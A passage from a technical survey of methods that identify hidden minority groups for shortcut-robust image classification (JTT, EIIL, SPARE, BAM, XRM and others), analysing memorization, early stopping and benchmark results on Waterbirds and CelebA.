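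The small example leaves out a good deal, including a core feature and label imbalance. All its exceptions are equally easy to memorize, so their margins all cross zero at the same moment, whereas a real network's errors would disappear gradually. Its first phase lasts only an instant, because the majority margins turn positive with the first step. Its features are fixed, while those of a real network change during training. It also leaves out the resemblance between members of a real group. Learning one member helps with the others, so a larger group should be fitted sooner than a small one. The example explains why there is a window and what makes it narrow, but it can't predict the epoch at which a particular network will leave it.

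### What happens when the first stage stops at the wrong time

On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues varied the length of the first stage, $T$, between 20 and 100 epochs. The final model's worst-group accuracy was high for $T$ between 40 and 60 and lower outside that range.

Memorization would produce the decline at large $T$. After 60 epochs, the identification model still misclassified most of the waterbirds on land, whereas a fully trained network misclassifies none of them. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, trained a network for 300 epochs without early stopping and again measured 100.0% training accuracy. These two measurements aren't points on the same training curve, because Liu and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001 and a strong penalty on large weights, which slow memorization, and standard training on Waterbirds normally uses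 neither. Both measurements also concern a group of 56 images, so they can't show whether a smaller group would take equally long to memorize.

In *Discovering Environments with XRM*, Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2024) plotted how the first model's training time affects the final model's accuracy. They split the Waterbirds training images by whether the first model misclassified them, then trained the final model with group DRO on the resulting groups. They varied the first model's training time up to 5,000 iterations. Worst-group accuracy peaked at 79% when the first model stopped at the best point and fell to 68% when it stopped too late. Standard training reached 61%, and group DRO with the true group labels reached 87%. Stopping late therefore lost 11 of the 18 points that the method had gained over standard training.

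The remaining 7 points may have nothing to do with the discovered groups. If each group combines a label with whether the first model was wrong, an empty error set leaves only the two labels as groups. Group DRO with those two groups reached 67.3% on Waterbirds in one version of the paper and 71.7% in another, so 68% is about what one would expect if the first stage had found nothing. The curve appears in the paper as motivation for XRM, the paper's own method, which judges examples by networks that did not train on them and needs no early stopping.

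### A method that fades without counting mistakes

Creager and colleagues' own method, environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), also starts from a first model, called the reference model. It searches for a way to split the training set so that the same reference model output goes with different labels in the two parts, rather than simply collecting that model's errors. If the reference model relies on the shortcut alone, the best split separates the examples that follow the shortcut from those that contradict it. Group DRO then trains the final model on the two parts.

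The search makes the following quantity as large as possible for each part:

$$\frac{1}{|P|}\,\left\| \sum_{i \in P} e_i\,\Phi(x_i) \right\|, \qquad e_i = \hat y_i - y_i$$

Here $P$ is the set of examples in the part, $|P|$ is their number, $\hat y_i$ is the reference model's prediction as a number between 0 and 1, and $\Phi(x_i)$ is its representation of the input. During the search, an example can belong partly to one part and partly to the other. Every term contains $e_i$, the difference between prediction and label, so the search depends on the model's mistakes even though it doesn't count them. Once the model has confidently fitted all the training examples, these differences are all close to zero, and the search has almost no signal left.

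On Waterbirds, Creager and colleagues stopped the reference model after one epoch and found that longer training made EIIL work worse. They suspect that the model relies mainly on the background early in training, which produces large differences between the groups, and that these differences persist in a well-trained model but give a weaker signal. With the one-epoch reference model, EIIL's worst-group accuracy was 78.7%, compared with 84.6% for group DRO with true group labels in their runs.

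EIIL did not need early stopping on a second dataset of handwritten digits in two colors. The color agrees with the label in 85% of the training images, and a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong. The reference model trained for 1,000 steps, as long as the final model did. Standard training on this dataset ends at a training accuracy of 86.3%, about what color alone would give, so the mistakes were still there at the end. This fits the memorization explanation, since EIIL needed early stopping only on the dataset where the network eventually fits all the training data.

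The digit experiments also show that early stopping can't help if the model doesn't prefer the shortcut. When Creager and colleagues lowered the share of wrong labels below 10%, the digit's shape became a better predictor than its color. The reference model then learned the shape, and EIIL failed. Standard training did well in that case, so there was less need for a fix.

### A proof that the groups separate early

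The observation that networks learn shortcuts first has some theory behind it. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, proved for a two-layer network that majority and minority examples receive different outputs in the first steps of training. In their model, each input is a sum of three parts,

$$x_i = v_{\text{core}} + v_{\text{spu}} + \xi_i$$

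where $v_{\text{core}}$ is the core feature of the example's class, $v_{\text{spu}}$ is one of several possible shortcut features and $\xi_i$ is noise. The feature vectors are perpendicular to each other. The label $y$ is +1 or -1, and the network minimizes the squared loss by gradient descent from random weights.

The proof has four main steps:

1. A 2020 result by Hu and colleagues implies that such a network behaves almost like a linear model early in training.
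2. At that point all outputs are close to zero, so each example's error is roughly its label. Every gradient step therefore moves the weights in nearly the same direction, the average of $y_i x_i$ over the training set.
3. In this average, a class's core feature counts once for every example of the class. A shortcut feature counts positively in one class and negatively in the other, so only the difference between the two counts remains. The noise mostly cancels if there are many more examples than input dimensions.
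4. The output for an example is approximately the sum of what its core feature, its shortcut and its noise contribute.

After $t$ steps of size $\eta$, the first two contributions are approximately

$$f_t(v_{\text{core}}) \approx \frac{2\eta\zeta^2 t}{d}\; y\,\|v_{\text{core}}\|^2\, \frac{n_y}{n}, \qquad f_t(v_{\text{spu}}) \approx \frac{2\eta\zeta^2 t}{d}\; y\,\|v_{\text{spu}}\|^2\, \frac{n_{y,s} - n_{-y,s}}{n}$$

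where $d$ is the number of input dimensions, $\zeta$ depends on the network's activation function, $n_y$ is the number of examples with label $y$, and $n_{y,s}$ is the number that also have the shortcut feature in question.

If a majority example and a minority example have the same label, their core features contribute equally to the output, but the shortcut pushes the majority example towards its label and the minority example away from it. When majority groups have at least $K$ members and minority groups at most $k$, the gap between the two outputs is proportional to $2\|v_{\text{spu}}\|^2 (K-k)/n$ and grows with every step. The effect of the noise grows at the same rate, so the groups are separable only if that effect is small compared with the gap. In the small example, the gap between the margins also grows at first, like $2(n_{\text{maj}} - n_{\text{min}})\,t$.

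A model can classify a minority example with a strong core feature correctly from the first training step and still give it a lower output than the majority examples of its class. Outputs may therefore help identify minority examples that errors miss. JTT's error set missed about 63% of the landbirds on water, and comparing outputs among landbirds alone might have found some of those that the model classified correctly but less confidently.

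The theorem requires at least $d^{1+\alpha}$ training examples for some constant $\alpha > 0$, which is more than a linear model in $d$ dimensions can memorize individually. It therefore establishes when the window opens but not when memorization closes it. The gap depends on $K-k$, so a smaller minority should separate more clearly, but the theorem does not guarantee this for very small groups. To extend the result from the linear model to the network, the proof bounds the share of poorly approximated examples in the whole training set. This does not rule out that a minority smaller than that share consists entirely of such examples.

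### How well early separation works in tests

Yang and colleagues built a method on this theory called SPARE (separate early and resample). It trains a network for one or two epochs, then clusters its outputs separately for each label, without using information about which outputs are wrong. In the second stage, the final model is trained on images from small clusters more often and those from large clusters less often.

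They compared it with other methods on Waterbirds, CelebA and two further image datasets. One contains colored digits in five classes, and in 99.5% of its training images the color matches the class. The other, UrbanCars, has two shortcuts at once, the background and an object next to the car. The worst-group accuracies were:

| Dataset | Standard training | JTT | EIIL | SPARE | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
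| Waterbirds | 62.6% | 83.1% | 83.5% | 91.6% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | 47.7% | 81.5% | 81.7% | 90.3% | 88.9% |
| Colored digits | 0.0% | 74.5% | 72.8% | 83.0% | 78.5% |
| UrbanCars | 28.4% | 55.8% | 50.6% | 76.9% | 75.2% |

SPARE did better than JTT and EIIL everywhere and slightly better than group DRO, which had the true group labels. Better identification explains only part of this. When Yang and colleagues combined SPARE's Waterbirds groups with JTT's reweighting, worst-group accuracy was 86.2%, about 3 points above JTT with its own error set. Both accuracies varied by about 3.5 points between runs, so that difference is uncertain. The other 5 points of SPARE's lead over JTT came from its sampling method.

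The most relevant test for an unknown group used Restricted ImageNet, which sorts part of ImageNet into nine broad classes and has no recorded shortcuts. Yang and colleagues trained a network on it from random weights and looked at the clusters at epochs 2, 4, 6 and 8. The network misclassified many frogs as insects, which they traced to the green leaves common in the insect pictures. They then labelled the backgrounds by hand and found that SPARE had identified 92.8% of the minority, JTT 82.6% and EIIL 78.8%.

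This network also illustrates the first phase, when errors are widespread. Yang and colleagues got their best EIIL results with a reference model trained for 4 epochs. The accuracies they list for EIIL's two groups imply that this model classified about 96% of the dogs correctly but only about 3% of the cats and 3% of the frogs. The training set has 147,873 images of dogs and only 6,500 of cats. An error set from that model would contain nearly every frog, with or without leaves, and would mainly show which classes are rare, which is already clear from the labels.

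The gain in final accuracy is harder to judge. SPARE raised accuracy on the minority of frogs from 80.8% to 92.3%, while EIIL lowered it to 69.2%. These percentages match 21, 24 and 18 correct answers out of 26. If the test group has only 26 pictures, SPARE's improvement is three more pictures classified correctly.

### Why updating the error set can do harm

If memorization empties an error set, it might also explain why frequent updates of the set lowered JTT's accuracy on Waterbirds.

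Part of the explanation fits. The final model trains on 100 copies of each image in the error set. In the small example, 100 copies would make the model memorize an image's noise 100 times as fast. The copied images would then be among the first that the final model gets right, and the next update would remove them from the error set.

The rest of the results fit this explanation less well. Average accuracy was lower with frequent updates, at 89.2% with an update every 10 epochs and 86.3% with one every 20, compared with 93.1% with one every 50. If memorization had emptied the error set, every image would have had the same weight again and JTT would have turned into standard training, which has an average accuracy of 97.3%. The 50-epoch schedule also did best, when this explanation predicts it should have done worst, because a longer interval gives the model more time to memorize before the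 next update.

Changes in the set's membership seem a better explanation. Liu and colleagues observed such changes in a related method, CVaR DRO, which at every step trains only on the fraction of examples with the highest loss. This set can't become empty, because some examples always have the highest loss. But the share of waterbirds on land that it included varied widely and at some points fell to 20%, whereas JTT's fixed set included nearly 90% of them throughout. CVaR DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 75.9%, close to that of JTT with frequent updates.

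When the set is updated to follow the model's current mistakes, a group loses its extra weight as soon as the model gets it right, and the model may later get it wrong again. This happens whether the model has memorized the group or learned its core feature, so the updating test is not good evidence that memorization contributes, although it probably does.

### Choosing the stopping point

The right number of epochs depends on the learning rate as well as the dataset. On Waterbirds, JTT stops after 60 epochs, SPARE after 2 and EIIL after 1. JTT used a learning rate of 0.00001 and SPARE used 0.0001. If EIIL's reference model used 0.001, the rate that Liu and colleagues chose for standard training, then epochs multiplied by learning rate is 0.0006 for JTT, 0.0002 for SPARE and 0.001 for EIIL. These products differ by at most a factor of five, while the epoch counts differ by up to a factor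 of 60, although the methods also differ in batch size and in the penalty on large weights. Anyone who copies a value of $T$ without the learning rate may stop too early or too late.

Choosing $T$ with group-labelled validation data, as Liu and colleagues did, means training both models for every candidate value. Tuning for average accuracy instead hurt JTT even more on CelebA than on Waterbirds, reducing worst-group accuracy from 81.1% to 40.6%, below the 47.2% of standard training. They found that tuning for average accuracy usually selects more epochs and a weaker penalty on large weights. Both make memorization easier, so the usual way of choosing settings tends to remove the mistakes JTT relies on. In Pezeshki and colleagues' comparison, EIIL's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds likewise drops from 78.7% to 64.5% without group-labelled validation data.

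Group labels can also be used to tune the first phase. On CivilComments, Creager and colleagues chose the reference model's settings by the final model's worst-group validation accuracy. This selected a reference model that gave every comment the same label, so its errors were all the comments with the other label. EIIL still raised worst-group accuracy from 61.6% to 67.0%, but it did so by balancing toxic and non-toxic comments rather than by discovering a hidden group.

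SPARE reduces the need for group labels but doesn't remove it. The theory limits the search to the first few epochs, and Yang and colleagues chose the epoch whose clusters best recovered the groups in the validation set, which doesn't require training a final model for each candidate. On Restricted ImageNet they had no such labels, so they inspected the images instead, which works if a person can recognize the shortcut by eye.

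In the small example, training accuracy stays at 95% throughout the middle phase and then jumps to 100%, so one could stop on the plateau without using group labels. A real network fits its exceptions at different times, which would blur the jump, and difficult or mislabelled examples would blur it further. With only five exceptions, the plateau would be at 99.9% and very hard to tell apart from the end of ordinary training.

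## Can a restricted or deliberately biased identification model avoid memorizing?

Early stopping limits how long the identification model trains. Other methods let it train longer but restrict it in other ways, such as by penalizing large weights, reducing its capacity, or preventing it from changing its features to fit single examples. Most of these restrictions make memorization slower or harder without ruling it out, so someone still has to choose how strong they should be.

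### Expensive weights

Weight decay adds a penalty on squared weights to the loss. It should hit memorization hardest, because each exception needs large weights of its own. The small example shows how strong the penalty has to be. Suppose the classifier trains to the end on

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i (1-m_i)^2 + \frac{\kappa}{2}\,\|w\|_2^2$$

where $\kappa$ is the strength of the penalty. The weight on the shortcut and the margin of an exception are then

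$$u = \frac{n_{\text{maj}}-n_{\text{min}}}{n+s+\kappa}, \qquad m_{\text{min}} = 1 - \frac{\kappa}{s+\kappa}\,(1+u)$$

and the margin is negative whenever

$$\kappa > \frac{s\,(n+s)}{n_{\text{maj}}-n_{\text{min}}-s} \approx 116$$

Above that value the classifier gets all 240 exceptions wrong however long it trains. At $\kappa$ = 1,000, the exceptions have a margin of -0.57 and the majority has +0.76. At $\kappa$ = 10, the exceptions end up with a margin of +0.83, so there are no errors to collect. With five exceptions the threshold is 104, so a small group needs about the same penalty as a larger one. If $s$ is larger than $n_{\text{maj}}-n_{\text{min}}$, no penalty is strong enough to keep the exceptions misclassified. The example also has no middle phase under this same condition.

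Methods usually combine weight decay and early stopping, as JTT does. *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) also trains its first model with the ordinary cross-entropy loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the right label. It then uses that model's predictions to choose which images a second model should learn to represent alike. This loss does not prevent memorization, so any protection has to come from settings such as weight decay and training length.

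### Small networks and frozen features

*A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (2021) proposes distrusting solutions that are too simple. A low-capacity network computes importance weights for the training examples, and a high-capacity network then trains with those weights. In tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, this avoided reliance on the shortcut and preserved useful features, while weights from a high-capacity network did not. According to the paper, a network with too much capacity learns more than the shortcut, so its weights also give less weight to examples that could teach the core feature. The right network size depends on the task, since the same network has more spare capacity on an easier task.

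Limiting a model's capacity to prevent memorization is harder when the hidden group is very small. Even the linear model that Puli and colleagues trained, which had 300 weights, could memorize about 100 exceptions. A network with too little capacity to memorize five exceptions would probably be unable to learn a shortcut from photographs.

A linear classifier on frozen features has few weights to train, and it can't change the features to suit individual examples. Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, built their method, uLA, on such a classifier. They first train an encoder by self-supervised learning, which uses no labels and teaches the network to give similar representations to altered versions of the same image. Then they freeze the encoder and train a linear classifier on its output. (For Waterbirds they used an encoder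 pretrained on ImageNet.)

The final model does not train on an error set. During training, uLA adds a term to its output for each possible label $y$:

$$\text{adjusted score of } y \;=\; h_y(x) + \eta \log \hat P\left(y \mid \hat y_{\text{lin}}(x)\right)$$

Here $h_y(x)$ is the final model's score for the label, $\hat y_{\text{lin}}(x)$ is the linear classifier's answer, $\hat P$ is an estimate of how often each label goes with that answer, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the added term. During training, the term supplies what the shortcut already predicts, so the final model has to learn the rest. The term is dropped afterward. If the linear classifier had memorized the training labels, the term alone would nearly fit them, leaving the final model very little to learn.

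The linear classifier seems to rely on the shortcut. In Corrupted CIFAR-10, each of ten kinds of object usually appears with its own kind of image corruption. In the version with 1% exceptions, the classifier scored 98.9% on new images with the same mix, but only 36.5% when objects and corruptions were paired at random. About a tenth of the random pairs match the usual pairing by chance, so if the classifier got all of those right, it got only about 30% of the exceptions right. These scores are for new images, so they don't directly show how many training exceptions the classifier had fitted. Freezing the features doesn't by itself prevent a linear classifier from fitting the exceptions. The largest Waterbirds models that Sagawa and colleagues trained were also linear classifiers on (expanded) frozen features, and they fitted every training example.

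### Learning from Failure

Instead of limiting the model, one can change how strongly each example pulls on it. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, train a biased model with the generalized cross-entropy loss, or GCE:

$$\text{GCE}(p) = \frac{1-p^q}{q}, \qquad 0 < q \le 1$$

As $q$ approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary loss $-\log p$. For larger $q$, differentiating with respect to the model's parameters $\theta$ gives

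$$\frac{\partial\, \text{GCE}}{\partial \theta} = -p^{q-1}\,\frac{\partial p}{\partial \theta} = p^q \left(-\frac{1}{p}\,\frac{\partial p}{\partial \theta}\right) = p^q\, \frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial \theta}$$

so the gradient is the ordinary one multiplied by $p^q$. With $q = 0.7$, an example at $p = 0.05$ keeps about 12% of its usual gradient, and one at $p = 0.9$ keeps about 93%. The loss comes from *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (2018), where the aim was to keep networks from fitting wrong labels. To a model that relies on the shortcut, an exception looks much like a wrong label.

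The biased model $f_B$ and the final model $f_D$ train at the same time. Each example's weight in the final model's loss is

$$W(x) = \frac{\text{CE}(f_B(x),y)}{\text{CE}(f_B(x),y)+\text{CE}(f_D(x),y)}$$

where CE is the ordinary cross-entropy loss. Suppose the biased model gives an exception's label a probability of 0.05 and the final model gives it 0.6. The weight is then 0.85. A majority example at 0.99 in the biased model and 0.9 in the final model gets a weight of 0.09. There is no error set that could become empty, but the weights can still lose their information. If both models fit everything equally well, every example has a weight of 0.5.

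The method depends heavily on the loss used to train the biased model. Nam and colleagues tested it on Colored MNIST, handwritten digits whose color matches the digit in 99% of training images. On digits colored at random, the method reached 74.0% accuracy when the biased model used GCE and 49.9% when it used the ordinary loss, which was no better than standard training (50.3%). On Corrupted CIFAR-10, the corresponding accuracies were 41.4%, 25.2% and 22.7%.

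Still, $p^q$ is never zero for an example with $p > 0$. Suppose an exception in a two-class problem affects only its own example-specific weights. Integrating the gradient then shows that raising $p$ from 0.05 to 0.5 takes about 3.5 times as long with GCE as with the ordinary loss. Starting from 0.01, it takes about 7 times as long. GCE also slows learning less as $p$ rises, so memorization speeds up once an exception is partly memorized.

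### Does a model trained this way still fit the minority?

The learning curves that Nam and colleagues published don't show whether a deliberately biased model avoids memorizing. Their biased model stays near chance on the exceptions, but a standard model in the same plot stays at about 50%, close to its test accuracy. The curves therefore probably show accuracy on new images, where a model that had memorized the exceptions in its training set would also fail.

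Hu, Tu and Sang (2023), in *Echoes*, trained one model with the ordinary loss and one with GCE for 30 epochs each and measured their errors on the training images. They used CelebA (with smiling as the label and gender and age as shortcuts) and UrbanCars. The error rates of all the minority groups fell with both losses. On CelebA, the ordinary model's error on the exceptions was close to zero by the end. *Diffusing DeBias* (2025) also warns that a first model can memorize the exceptions within very few epochs.

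The errors can also disappear because the model learns the intended feature, not just because it memorizes the exceptions. Lee, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing*, tested GCE models on BFFHQ, a set of face photographs labeled young or old, with gender as the shortcut. Their test set contains only exceptions, so a model that answered by gender alone would score close to 0%. The GCE model scored 55.8% at the end of training. Since these were new faces, it must have learned something about age. GCE failed to keep the model on the shortcut even though only 192 of the 19,200 training images were exceptions.

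Lee and colleagues therefore try to remove the exceptions from the biased model's training data. Their method, BiasEnsemble, trains five GCE models for 1,000 steps each from different random starting points. An image stays in the data if at least three of them give its label a probability of 0.99 or more. The biased model then trains on the remaining images for the full 50,000 steps. With this change, the biased model's accuracy on the BFFHQ exceptions fell to 38.0%, and the final model's accuracy rose from 69.2% to 75.1%. The method still depends on early stopping, but only in the five short runs used to select the data.

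*Echoes* gradually removes the exceptions from the biased model's training. After each epoch, it multiplies the weight of every misclassified example by a factor below 1 if the model already does reasonably well on that example's class. Examples with low weights in the biased model then get high weights when the final model is trained.

### A variable that does the memorizing

Li, Liu and Hu (2023), in *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance*, give the first model a different place to store what it memorizes. Their method, BAM, adds a trainable variable $b_i$ to the network's output for each training example:

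$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell\left(f_\theta(x_i)+\lambda b_i,\; y_i\right)$$

The variable has one entry per class and starts at zero. When the network gets an exception wrong, the example's own $b_i$ can still bring its loss down, and the example then has little effect on the network's training. Majority examples rely less on their variables because the network quickly fits them through the shortcut. Li and colleagues remove all the variables before collecting errors, so the examples that the variables had been correcting show up as mistakes. On Waterbirds, the variables of the minority groups were generally further from zero than those of the majority groups, as expected.

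In the small example with squared loss, training BAM's variables and the weights together to convergence gives the same weights as weight decay with $\kappa = \lambda^2$. Li and colleagues cite an earlier proof of a similar equivalence for networks that behave almost like linear models. In the example, the exceptions stay misclassified permanently if $\lambda$ is above about 10.8. With $\lambda = 5$, the classifier eventually memorizes them and gives them a margin of +0.62.

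The Waterbirds results follow a similar pattern. This table shows the final model's worst-group accuracy after a long first stage:

| $\lambda$ | 80 epochs | 100 epochs | 120 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no variables) | 82.2% | 75.2% | 68.9% |
| 5 | 83.5% | 77.4% | 75.7% |
| 20 | 84.7% | 81.8% | 77.2% |
| 50 | 88.6% | 88.2% | 86.9% |
| 70 | 88.8% | 88.8% | 88.5% |

A weak setting only delays the decline, while a strong one almost removes it. When Li and colleagues chose the best settings for each $\lambda$, the variables mattered much less: accuracy was 87.1% without them and 89.9% with $\lambda = 0.5$. Their main benefit is that training no longer has to stop at the right time. The long runs lasted 120 epochs at a learning rate of 0.00001, only twice as long as JTT's first stage, so although Li and colleagues describe them as full convergence, the table doesn't show what happens much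 later.

BAM also keeps training the same network in its second stage instead of starting a new one, which improved accuracy even when the error sets were identical. Its lead over JTT (89.2% to 86.8% on Waterbirds, 83.5% to 78.7% on CelebA) is therefore not all due to better identification. The table above is better evidence for the variables, since only $\lambda$ changes from row to row.

### The cost of too much restriction

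A model with too little restriction memorizes the exceptions and leaves the error set empty, while one with too much also makes mistakes on the majority, which is so large that even a low error rate can produce enough mistakes to outnumber the exceptions. If a restricted model gets every exception wrong in a training set the size of Waterbirds, along with 5% of the majority, the error set's precision is about 51% with 240 exceptions but only 2% with five.

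BiasEnsemble allows a direct look at this trade-off, because Lee and colleagues tried a stricter voting rule as well. They describe it in a way that contradicts their numbers, but the numbers fit a rule that keeps an image only if all five models are confident about it. The discarded images play the part of an error set. The recall and precision below follow from the group sizes and the shares of each group that stayed in the data:

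| Dataset | Exceptions | Majority vote: recall / precision | All five: recall / precision | Final accuracy, majority vote / all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 491 of 55,000 | 99% / 96% | 100% / 22% | 81.2% / 80.5% |
| BFFHQ | 192 of 19,200 | 76% / 9% | 98% / 2% | 75.1% / 70.0% |
| Dogs & Cats | 80 of 8,117 | 91% / 7% | 99% / 2% | 81.5% / 76.9% |
| BAR | 14 of 1,775 | 49% / 19% | 94% / 2% | 73.4% / 71.8% |

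In Dogs & Cats the shortcut is the animal's color, and in BAR, a set of photographs of people in action, it is the place. The strict rule finds nearly every exception, but on the three photographic datasets it also throws out 36% to 43% of the majority, and final accuracy drops on all three.

In another test, Lee and colleagues used the true group labels to choose the biased model's training data. On BFFHQ, removing 80% of the exceptions raised final accuracy from 62.1% to 79.4%. Removing 80% of the majority as well lowered it to 69.1%. The biased model needs to train on few exceptions but enough majority examples to learn the shortcut thoroughly.

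These accuracies are probably too high, because Lee and colleagues report the best test accuracy each run reached. On BFFHQ and Dogs & Cats, the test set contains only exceptions, so a model could improve on it while getting worse on the majority. *BiasEdit* (2026) reports this for another method, SelecMix, which had the highest accuracy on the exceptions in three of the paper's four datasets but lost substantial accuracy on the majority.

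### Who sets the strength?

Each method has at least one setting that determines how much it restricts the first model:

| Method | Main settings for the first model | How its authors chose them |
|---|---|---|
| JTT | Training time, weight decay | Worst-group accuracy on labelled validation data |
| uLA | Training steps of the linear classifier | Accuracy balanced over inferred groups |
| Learning from Failure | $q = 0.7$ | Copied from the 2018 paper on noisy labels |
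| BiasEnsemble | Threshold of 0.99, 1,000 steps, five models | Same values on every dataset |
| BAM | $\lambda$, training time | Worst-group accuracy, or the accuracy gap between classes |

Using a fixed value such as $q = 0.7$ requires no group labels, but that value may not suit a new dataset. Tsirigotis and colleagues also count Learning from Failure among the methods that need labelled validation data to perform best.

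uLA infers its validation groups from the linear classifier. It sorts the validation images by their label and by the classifier's answer, and then looks at the final model's accuracy in each of these groups. Tuned this way, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.1% on Waterbirds and 86.5% on CelebA, where Tsirigotis and colleagues list 86.0% and 81.1% for JTT tuned with group labels. They also tried inferring the groups with a network trained end to end, which may fit the whole training set. The correlation between validation score and test accuracy on Corrupted CIFAR-10 was then 0.69, compared with 0.82 for the linear classifier. The confidence intervals overlap, so this is modest support for frozen features.

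Without group labels, BAM stops the second stage when the class accuracies are closest to each other. This gave 89.1% on Waterbirds, practically the same as with group labels, and 80.1% on CelebA, compared with 83.5% with group labels. Li and colleagues prove that equal accuracy across groups implies equal accuracy across classes, but the reverse doesn't hold. If each class has the same share of exceptions and the model gets all of them wrong, the class accuracies still match. The rule nevertheless worked in their tests with balanced classes, where the minority groups made up about 9% of each class or more. With only a handful of exceptions, the gap between classes would barely depend on whether the model got them right.

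Recent work still uses short training. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) trains its identification model for a single epoch on BiasedMNIST, another set of colored digits, and finds that its predictions closely follow the color. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) lists worst-group accuracies of 88.5% on Waterbirds and 88.8% on CelebA for *Correct-N-Contrast*, both higher than JTT's. But the JTT figures are the original ones from 2021, and the two methods also differ in their second stage, so we can't tell from these accuracies which first model found the exceptions better.

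## Does judging each example by a model that never saw it restore the signal?

A model can memorize only the examples it trained on. To predict any other example, it has to use features that carry over from its training data, and if it relies on the shortcut, it gets an unseen exception wrong however long it trains. Held-out predictions, which a model makes for examples it did not train on, should therefore still reveal the exceptions after training error has reached zero.

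We can get held-out predictions for the whole training set by splitting it into two random halves and training a classifier on each. In the small example, each half has about 2,278 majority examples and 120 exceptions. Each classifier memorizes its own 120 exceptions, but gives the 120 in the other half a margin of -0.86 and the majority examples there a margin of +0.86. The held-out mistakes are then exactly the 240 exceptions, even if training continues.

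### What two ordinary networks would find

Unlike the classifier in the small example, a real network also learns something about the birds, so it classifies some exceptions correctly without having trained on them. A held-out test misses those exceptions. Pezeshki and colleagues start from a worst-group test accuracy of about 62% for standard training on Waterbirds, and estimate that two ordinary networks, each trained on half the data, would each still classify roughly half of the minority correctly.

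Sagawa and colleagues' fully trained network had an accuracy of 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. If two networks, each trained on half the data, did as well on each other's half, they would misclassify roughly 129 of the 4,795 images, including about 22 of the 56 waterbirds on land. Recall would be 40% and precision 17%. JTT's error set had about the same precision (19%) but a recall of 87.5%. Held-out errors are therefore far better than the errors of a fully trained network on its own training data, where it makes none, but they include fewer members of the group than the errors of a network stopped early at the right time.

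Pezeshki and colleagues seem to overstate the effect of missing half of the exceptions when they argue that it would spread the shortcut evenly over the two groups that the method discovers. The split would be even only if the networks also misclassified half of the majority. In the count above, waterbirds on land are still about 14 times as common among the mistakes as in the training set. The missed exceptions also need the least help, because the networks already classify those birds correctly.

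But held-out mistakes are more common on difficult images. Among images of waterbirds on land, the misclassified ones would tend to be those where the bird is hard to see. A final model that gives those images extra weight learns the core feature from the poorest examples.

### Cross-risk minimization step by step

Pezeshki and colleagues' method, cross-risk minimization (XRM), deliberately makes the two networks worse at the task, so that they rely on the shortcut and get nearly all exceptions wrong. It works as follows:

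1. **Split.** For each training example, a coin flip decides which of two networks, called twins, trains on it. The other twin holds it out.
2. **Train.** Each twin takes a training step on its own half. The loss is the ordinary cross-entropy, averaged within each class before adding up the classes, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.
3. **Flip labels.** For each example, the method looks at the label that the held-out twin considers most likely. With a probability that depends on that twin's confidence, this label replaces the example's current one.
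4. **Repeat** the second and third steps until the twins converge.
5. **Choose the settings.** The method runs with ten random combinations of learning rate, weight decay and batch size. It keeps the pair of twins whose final labels differ from the original labels in the most examples.
6. **Assign groups.** An example goes into the "mistake" set if either twin gets its original label wrong, and into the other set if both get it right.

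If there are $C$ classes and the held-out twin gives its preferred label a probability of $p$, the probability of adopting that label is

$$\left(p - \frac{1}{C}\right)\frac{C}{C-1}$$

With two classes this is $2p - 1$, so a prediction made with 90% confidence changes the label with probability 0.8, and one made with 50% confidence never does. Untrained twins give all classes about equal probability, so their random early mistakes cause almost no flips. If the held-out twin predicts the label that the example already has, the label stays the same.

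The method repeats this draw at every iteration, so even a low-confidence mistake will probably flip the label eventually. At a confidence of 0.6, the chance of a flip is only 0.2 per iteration, but the chance that the original label survives ten iterations is about 11%. A flipped label can also flip back if the held-out twin later predicts the original one. Over a long run, the labels should therefore end up close to the held-out predictions.

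Label imbalance probably explains why JTT's error set contains many waterbirds on water, and the class-balanced loss should reduce the effect of that imbalance. The last step also works on validation images, which neither twin trained on. Combining each label with the two sets gives four groups on Waterbirds, in both the training and validation data. Engineers can then tune the final model by its accuracy on the inferred group where it does worst, without human group labels.

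The comparison in the last step has to use the original labels, because the flipped ones mostly agree with the twins. (The short program printed in the paper's appendix overwrites the training labels as it flips them and then compares the twins' answers with the overwritten ones. Anyone who copies it should save the originals first.)

### Why flipping removes the need to stop early

An exception to the shortcut normally pushes a network to learn the core feature or memorize the example. Once its label has flipped, the example follows the shortcut and no longer pushes the network to do either.

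If all 240 labels flip in the small example, each twin trains only on data that fits the shortcut, and its weight on the shortcut rises from 0.86 to 0.96. The exceptions' margins, measured against their original labels, are then -0.96 in the twin that held them out and -1 in the twin that trained on them. Both twins get every exception wrong at the end of training, so the mistakes never vanish.

Timing still matters early in training, when flipping competes with learning the core feature. Networks tend to learn the shortcut first, so they misclassify most held-out exceptions with growing confidence, and the labels flip before the twins have learned much about birds from those examples. On Waterbirds, Pezeshki and colleagues found that flips occurred almost exclusively in the two smallest groups, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, and that the flipped share levelled off during training.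 The twins also gave nearly identical outputs for each image, so it makes little difference that a mistake by either one is enough.

Choosing settings by the number of flips is harder to justify in general. Pezeshki and colleagues show that this number correlates with the final model's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. But the count includes confident mistakes on difficult majority images as well as the exceptions it is meant to measure. The runs in their plot flipped roughly 6% to 7% of the labels, whereas exceptions make up 5% of the training set, so some of the flipped labels must have belonged to majority images. The rule also fails when the twins misclassify every example of one class, which produces a very high count. Pezeshki and colleagues discard such runs.

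The exact settings don't seem to matter much, at least on Waterbirds. In a separate test over a grid of learning rates and weight decays, the combination with the most flips led to a worst-group accuracy of 87.3%, and neighboring combinations with quite different values did nearly as well.

### XRM's groups compared with human labels

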